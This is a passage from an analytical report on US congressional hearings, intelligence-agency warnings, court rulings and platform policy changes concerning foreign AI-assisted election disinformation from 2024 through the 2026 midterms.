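Ossoff also asked Walker how well Google could find covert foreign content without a warning from the government. Walker said the company had 500 analysts and researchers tracking between 270 and 300 foreign cyberattack groups. Ossoff asked whether Google was mostly on top of the problem or could not know how much it was missing. Walker said "the humble and probably accurate statement would be the latter". The companies' takedown figures therefore cover only the content they caught, which is an unknown share of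 the total.

Outside researchers might have helped with such estimates, but Warner said lawsuits and bullying had driven many of them out. He cited the end of election disinformation work at the Stanford Internet Observatory and of a research project at Harvard's Shorenstein Center.

### The free-speech objection

Rubio again raised his concern from May about foreign operations that amplify sincere American opinions. He gave the example of an American who thinks the United States should have stayed out of the war in Ukraine. He said it is easy to remove the Russian bots that spread that person's posts, but the American then looks like a Russian asset.

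Rubio and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, based their arguments on how platforms had treated the New York Post's 2020 story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Twitter locked the newspaper's account on the day the story ran. Rubio blamed the letter in which former intelligence officials suggested a Russian operation, but they released it five days later. Clegg said that Facebook had reduced the story's prominence for a few days so that its outside fact-checkers could examine it, but they never did. Rubio asked whether the fact-checkers had demoted the officials' letter, and Clegg said he did not believe so. Clegg told Cotton that Meta regretted demoting the story and no longer demoted stories this way. Walker said Google had investigated independently and left the material up.

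The case strongly supports the objection, because Facebook limited the spread of a news story during a presidential campaign without any finding that it was false or foreign. Companies that wait for proof are less likely to repeat that mistake, but they may act too late against a fake that appears two days before the vote.

Cotton also doubted that the foreign material mattered much. He said the committee's report had found that Twitter users produced more election content in about three hours in 2016 than all the Russian agents combined. He was more worried about adversaries deleting voter registration files or cutting off a city's electricity on election day. He mocked the alarm over AI-made pictures of Donald Trump rescuing ducks and geese. Smith agreed that such pictures were not among his greatest worries. When Clegg distinguished playful uses of AI from dangerous ones, Cotton asked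 who would draw the line. He did not trust the fact-checkers or the government to draw it neutrally.

Cotton's comparison suggests that Russian posts were a tiny share of the debate, but it doesn't show how many people saw them. Even a small operation can do harm. Warner recalled that Russia tried in 2016 to provoke violence in Texas between a pro-Muslim group and a separatist group, and said that only law enforcement had prevented injuries.

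King and Warner answered that the line should be drawn at foreign origin, as King had argued in May. Warner said that Americans had a right to say anything, however crazy, but that foreign intelligence services had no right to pick out and amplify material to divide the country.

This works well for the Doppelganger pages, which no American wrote and which Rubio also wanted removed, but less well for a case like the laptop story, in which former officials wrongly suspected foreign involvement. It also does not remove the stigma that worried Rubio. Companies may still have to judge content, too. Walker said that Google often has less information about users' behavior than a social network does, and that looking for foreign influence inherently involved "some sort of an assessment of the nature of the content".

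### California's deepfake laws in court

Cotton asked how the companies would comply with three laws on election deepfakes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just signed. Walker and Clegg said they were still studying the laws. Courts soon ruled on two of them.

AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterward, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. It relied on lawsuits for enforcement, although Cotton said the laws would criminalize deepfakes. It allowed parody that carried a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI version of Harris's voice, sued on the day Newsom signed the bill. His lawyers argue in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that the required label was too big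 to fit on his videos.

On October 2, 2024, federal judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839, leaving California without a broad ban on deceptive election deepfakes in the last month of the campaign. Another state law still required candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their ads, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported.

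Mendez ruled against both laws, which X and other companies had challenged, in August 2025. He found that AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove deceptive election content, conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, according to The Washington Times (2025). He struck down AB 2839 on free-speech grounds. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that he accepted California's compelling interest in protecting elections but found that the state had not chosen the least restrictive way to do it. California appealed that September, and the parties were still filing briefs in March 2026.

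The rulings support Cotton's view that a state may not restrict political deepfakes this broadly. They do not stop Meta from labeling a fake under its own rules or affect the Justice Department's seizure of counterfeit news sites.

### The numbers Warner asked for

Warner repeatedly asked how many Americans had seen the fake Fox News and Washington Post pages. He wanted the companies to publish figures before the election, because voters might be more wary if they knew that millions of people had seen a fake. View counts would also have helped test Cotton's claim that the Russian material was too small to matter.

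Warner also asked the companies for data on how many Russian ads had got past their checks, what the ads contained and who had bought them. Walker said Google had found less than $4,000 of spending on such ads in 2016. Warner replied that the Treasury Department had said as recently as January 2024 that Google and Meta repeatedly let Russian influence actors, including some under sanctions, use their advertising tools.

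Warner's last question was how many extra staff each company would have ready around the election. Smith had called the 48 hours before the election the most dangerous period, and Warner thought the 48 hours after the polls closed could be just as bad, especially in a close race. Clegg said Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent around $5 billion on it in the past year. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, distrusted the headcount, and Warner said most outside observers thought the companies had cut back.

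According to Broadband Breakfast, Warner and Klobuchar had also written to technology executives about staffing and the impersonation of news organizations, asking for answers by October 1. At the hearing, Warner asked for preliminary figures sooner, by the middle of the following week.

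## From the 2024 vote to the 2026 midterms: what became of the warnings and the Center

Five days after the September hearing, the ODNI published its fullest public account of how foreign governments were using AI in the campaign. The account was one of a series of election updates that began in July and, from early September, came out 60, 45, 30 and 15 days before the vote.

### The ODNI's autumn updates

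ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) said that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations, but that the agencies had not seen it "revolutionize" them. VOA reported that an intelligence official told reporters AI was "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". Walker and Clegg had told the committee much the same thing. The agencies and the companies exchanged leads, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate investigations would be.

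Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, though not all of it had spread widely. The content favored Donald Trump, attacked Kamala Harris and her party, and played on divisive issues such as immigration. Iranian operators used AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish. Pro-China accounts used AI-made news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drug use, immigration and abortion. The agencies did not see China using AI to change the election's outcome.

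The ODNI said the risk depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in AI tools without being detected, develop their own sophisticated models, and get the content to the right audience. Most of its examples of ways to reach an audience were familiar, such as passing material to a prominent person, posting it on a counterfeit news site or presenting it as a leak.

Russia also used simpler methods. The agencies blamed it for a staged video in which a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run, and for altered videos of Harris's speeches.

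The other updates paid less attention to AI. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) reported no efforts to interfere in the conduct of the election. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) reported that Russia preferred Trump and Iran preferred Harris. It also reported that China was staying out of the presidential race but trying to influence congressional races where it saw a candidate of either party as a threat to its interests, especially over Taiwan.

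The late-October update came closest to what Rubio had asked for in May. Two weeks before the vote, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) told the public that Russian actors had made and spread false material accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, of illegal activity earlier in his career. The agencies had examined the material and found several signs of manipulation. But the warning was one paragraph in a written bulletin, far short of the hurricane warning Rubio had in mind.

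### Three joint statements before the vote

In the last two weeks of the campaign, the ODNI, the FBI and CISA issued three joint statements blaming Russia for new fakes. The first, on October 25, was about a video of someone ripping up ballots in Pennsylvania (ODNI, 2024). The second came on November 1 and the last on November 4 (ODNI, 2024), the day before the election.

| Fake | Who had already rebutted it | Joint statement | Time since it appeared |
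|---|---|---|---|
| Video of someone ripping up ballots in Pennsylvania | Bucks County election officials | October 25 | About a day |
| Video of supposed Haitians voting illegally in Georgia | Georgia's secretary of state | November 1 | Described only as "recent" |
| Video accusing someone associated with the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer | Nobody named | November 1 | Not stated |
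| Video of an interview alleging election fraud in Arizona | Arizona's secretary of state | November 4 | Described only as "recent" |
| Article claiming that officials in swing states planned election fraud | Nobody named | November 4 | Described only as "recently" posted |

The federal response in the Pennsylvania case easily met King's 48-hour standard. The video took off on a Thursday afternoon, county officials were countering it within three hours, and the federal agencies responded on Friday (Associated Press, 2024). The timing of the other responses is less clear. The agencies said the activity in their last statement had continued since the previous Friday, which suggests a delay of no more than about three days. But that statement came out late on Monday, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and Iran ramping up influence campaigns targeting U.S. voters* (2024), too late for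 anyone who had voted early.

The statements did what King wanted, because each one told voters that the material came from Russia. They only partly answered Rubio. Three agencies had shown that they could speak together at short notice, as officials had in 2020, but in every case they were confident enough to say who was responsible. For the Pennsylvania and Georgia videos, they said they relied partly on the past activities of other Russian influence actors. A new operator would have no such record, so attribution might take longer.

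Most of the videos were also about voting itself. Election officials can check claims about ballots against their own procedures and records, but they usually can't check what a candidate said in private. The bribery video was closer to Rubio's example, and the agencies named no state or local official who had rebutted it.

The agencies did not mention AI in any of the three statements. Russia may still have used AI to make the videos, but a person can tear up fake ballots on camera without it, and software that looks for AI-made images would not flag the footage. The agencies' warning was useful either way. CISA advised voters to look to trusted official sources, especially state and local election officials, who had been first to rebut three of the five fakes.

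Warner had worried about the 48 hours after the polls closed. The agencies expected foreign operations to continue until the inauguration, and said some Russian efforts aimed to incite violence whoever won. ODNI's *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* also did not rule out that a ransomware attack could accidentally crash systems that election offices needed.

### What Meta counted

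After the September hearing, the three companies answered further questions in writing. The printed record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2025), lists replies from Fred Humphries for Microsoft, from Walker for Google, and from Meta. The Google exchange takes up about 30 pages.

On December 3, Clegg (2024) published Meta's review of the year, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) reported that during major elections around the world, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation rated by Meta's fact-checking partners. Clegg also told reporters that covert networks had largely failed to build a significant audience on Facebook and Instagram or to use AI effectively (Carrier Management, 2024).

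This is good evidence that AI fakes did not flood Meta's platforms in 2024. It doesn't measure their influence, because the figure is a share of the posts that fact-checkers rated, and one widely shared recording can matter more than hundreds of posts that nobody sees. The figure also leaves out fakes that fact-checkers never found and those that spread elsewhere, such as the New Hampshire robocall. It doesn't show how many Americans saw the Doppelganger pages, which Warner had asked about.

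### Meta ends US fact-checking

In early 2025, Meta moved to end its independent fact-checking program in the United States. In a February letter, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) warned that the decision would let disinformation "flood Meta's platforms once again". They noted that several members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, had expressed serious concerns.

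Later that month, Meta (2025) told members of Congress that its systems for managing content had grown too complicated and made too many mistakes. The company was removing most demotions of posts that its software predicted might break the rules, and it would require much more confidence before taking a post down.

This was a reasonable response to Rubio and Cotton's complaint in September about Facebook's demotion of the Hunter Biden laptop story. But the change also weakened Clegg's answer to Ossoff that Meta would label a proven deepfake with no known author and could reduce its circulation, because someone first has to prove that it is fake. In Slovakia, Facebook had labeled the recording of Šimečka after AFP's fact-checkers examined it, and Meta was giving up that kind of help in the United States. Without US fact-checkers, Meta would also find it harder to repeat its 1 percent calculation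 for an American election.

Before the 2026 midterms, the office of California Democrat Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) released a letter to Meta from a group of legislators. They recalled that Meta had invited lawmakers to Menlo Park to see its election war rooms in earlier elections, and called its 2026 approach "inadequate". They asked how many staff and how much money Meta was devoting to US elections, compared with 2020 and 2024. Warner had asked for similar staffing details two years earlier.

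### The Center is scaled back

The government made larger changes. Earlier in 2025, the Trump administration had closed units working on foreign influence at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department, according to Just Security's *What Just Happened?*. The FBI unit was the Foreign Influence Task Force, which Walker had said Google would notify about an unattributed deepfake. At Homeland Security, the administration cut CISA's work against election disinformation. Rubio was Secretary of State by then.

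On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganization called ODNI 2.0. Together with earlier cuts, it would reduce the office's staff by about 35 percent from its January level, according to Nextgov's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025). In its announcement, ODNI promised to eliminate redundant work, save money and expose the politicization of intelligence. In its *Fact Sheet*, the office called itself "bloated" and said it would be "refocusing" the functions of the Center and two others.

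Gabbard said she was scaling back the Center because other agencies already monitored foreign influence and because, she alleged, the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech and censoring political opponents. She also criticized its "hyper-focus" on elections. Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million* reports that the Center's core functions would merge into other operations.

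Gabbard's claim that the Center was redundant would have been stronger a year earlier. Other intelligence agencies still collected information about Russia, Iran and China, but Just Security described the Center as the last federal body dedicated to tracking this kind of foreign interference. The Center also brought the agencies' work together and largely handled the notification framework. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies foreign disinformation, rejected Gabbard's claim.

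The charge of censorship reflects a real dispute about how officials and platforms had treated political speech. But the example that dominated the Senate hearings, the laptop story, dates from 2020, two years before the Center opened. In its public updates and joint statements in 2024, the ODNI told voters about foreign material and did not order anyone to remove it. Officials could still have applied improper pressure in private, but the Center's public warnings are poor evidence of censorship.

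Defenders of the reorganization saw it as a return to the ODNI's basic mission. ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025) collected praise for it, including an unnamed Senate source's comment to Breitbart that Gabbard had "knocked it out of the park".

Brooking said Gabbard was terminating the Center "in all but name". The distinction mattered because the statute bars closing the Center before the end of 2028. It doesn't require the Center to close then, although news reports described it as due to expire. By calling the change a refocusing, Gabbard avoided announcing a closure. The Center's other legal duties still applied, including its role as the government's primary organization for analyzing foreign influence. It's hard to see how it could perform that role after most of its work had moved elsewhere.

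### The 2026 midterms

In a prime-time address in July 2026, Trump warned that foreign governments could attack American election systems and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. He offered no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election or miscounted ballots, which officials in 2024 called interference. The Chinese activity he cited was the legal acquisition of voter rolls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*. The article, which drew on an interview with Jessica Brandt, the Center's former director, said the administration had rolled back many of the defenses built under Obama, Biden and Trump in his first term.

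In October the intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified assessment of threats to the midterms. Warner, now the committee's vice chairman, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described it to reporters on October 21. They said that Russia was again spreading disinformation to hurt Democrats and undermine confidence in voting, that China was making more targeted efforts, and that Iran and North Korea were also active (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Himes said there was no sign that any country had the ability or intent to interfere with the election itself.

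This informed the public much less directly than the 2024 updates did. Two members of one party were describing a classified document, and they could not give details of what Russia was spreading. KSL's *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* reported that the White House and the ODNI did not immediately comment. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*, noted that the lawmakers reported better access to intelligence under Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence. That access helps Congress oversee the agencies, but lawmakers can tell voters only what they are allowed to repeat.

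Warner also mentioned fake AI-made ads attacking two Democratic Senate candidates, James Talarico in Texas and Ossoff in Georgia. He was citing news reports, not the briefing, and KSL's report does not identify who made the ads, so they are not evidence of foreign AI use.

Warner and Himes also worried that Trump might make unsupported claims about foreign interference to contest the results. They asked Clayton and John Ratcliffe, now the CIA director, for assurances that both officials would be available on election day. Ratcliffe had helped expose the Iranian operation in 2020. Himes said that even if the intelligence was classified, he could go on television and say that nobody had briefed him on anything to support the president's claim. He told Matishak and other reporters that this would not end a crisis but was "the first step". Himes was preparing for a false claim from the president,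 to whom the intelligence agencies report, rather than the kind of fake recording Rubio had asked about in 2024.

### What the 2024 assessments could miss

AI companies can see some operations that governments and platforms miss. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has reported banning accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns since 2024. In August 2024, it banned accounts in an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments about the US election. OpenAI said most of the social media posts it found drew little or no engagement.

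That case fits the intelligence official's description of AI as an accelerant, because ChatGPT helped produce the material but did not attract an audience for it.

AI that argues with people directly could have a different effect. Walker and Clegg based their 2024 assessments on the operations they had caught, which mainly used AI to make posts, articles and images, so those assessments are little evidence of what a persuasive chatbot could do.

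A Russian operator posing as a voter in Georgia could use AI to hold many conversations at once, but would still have to find people willing to talk.
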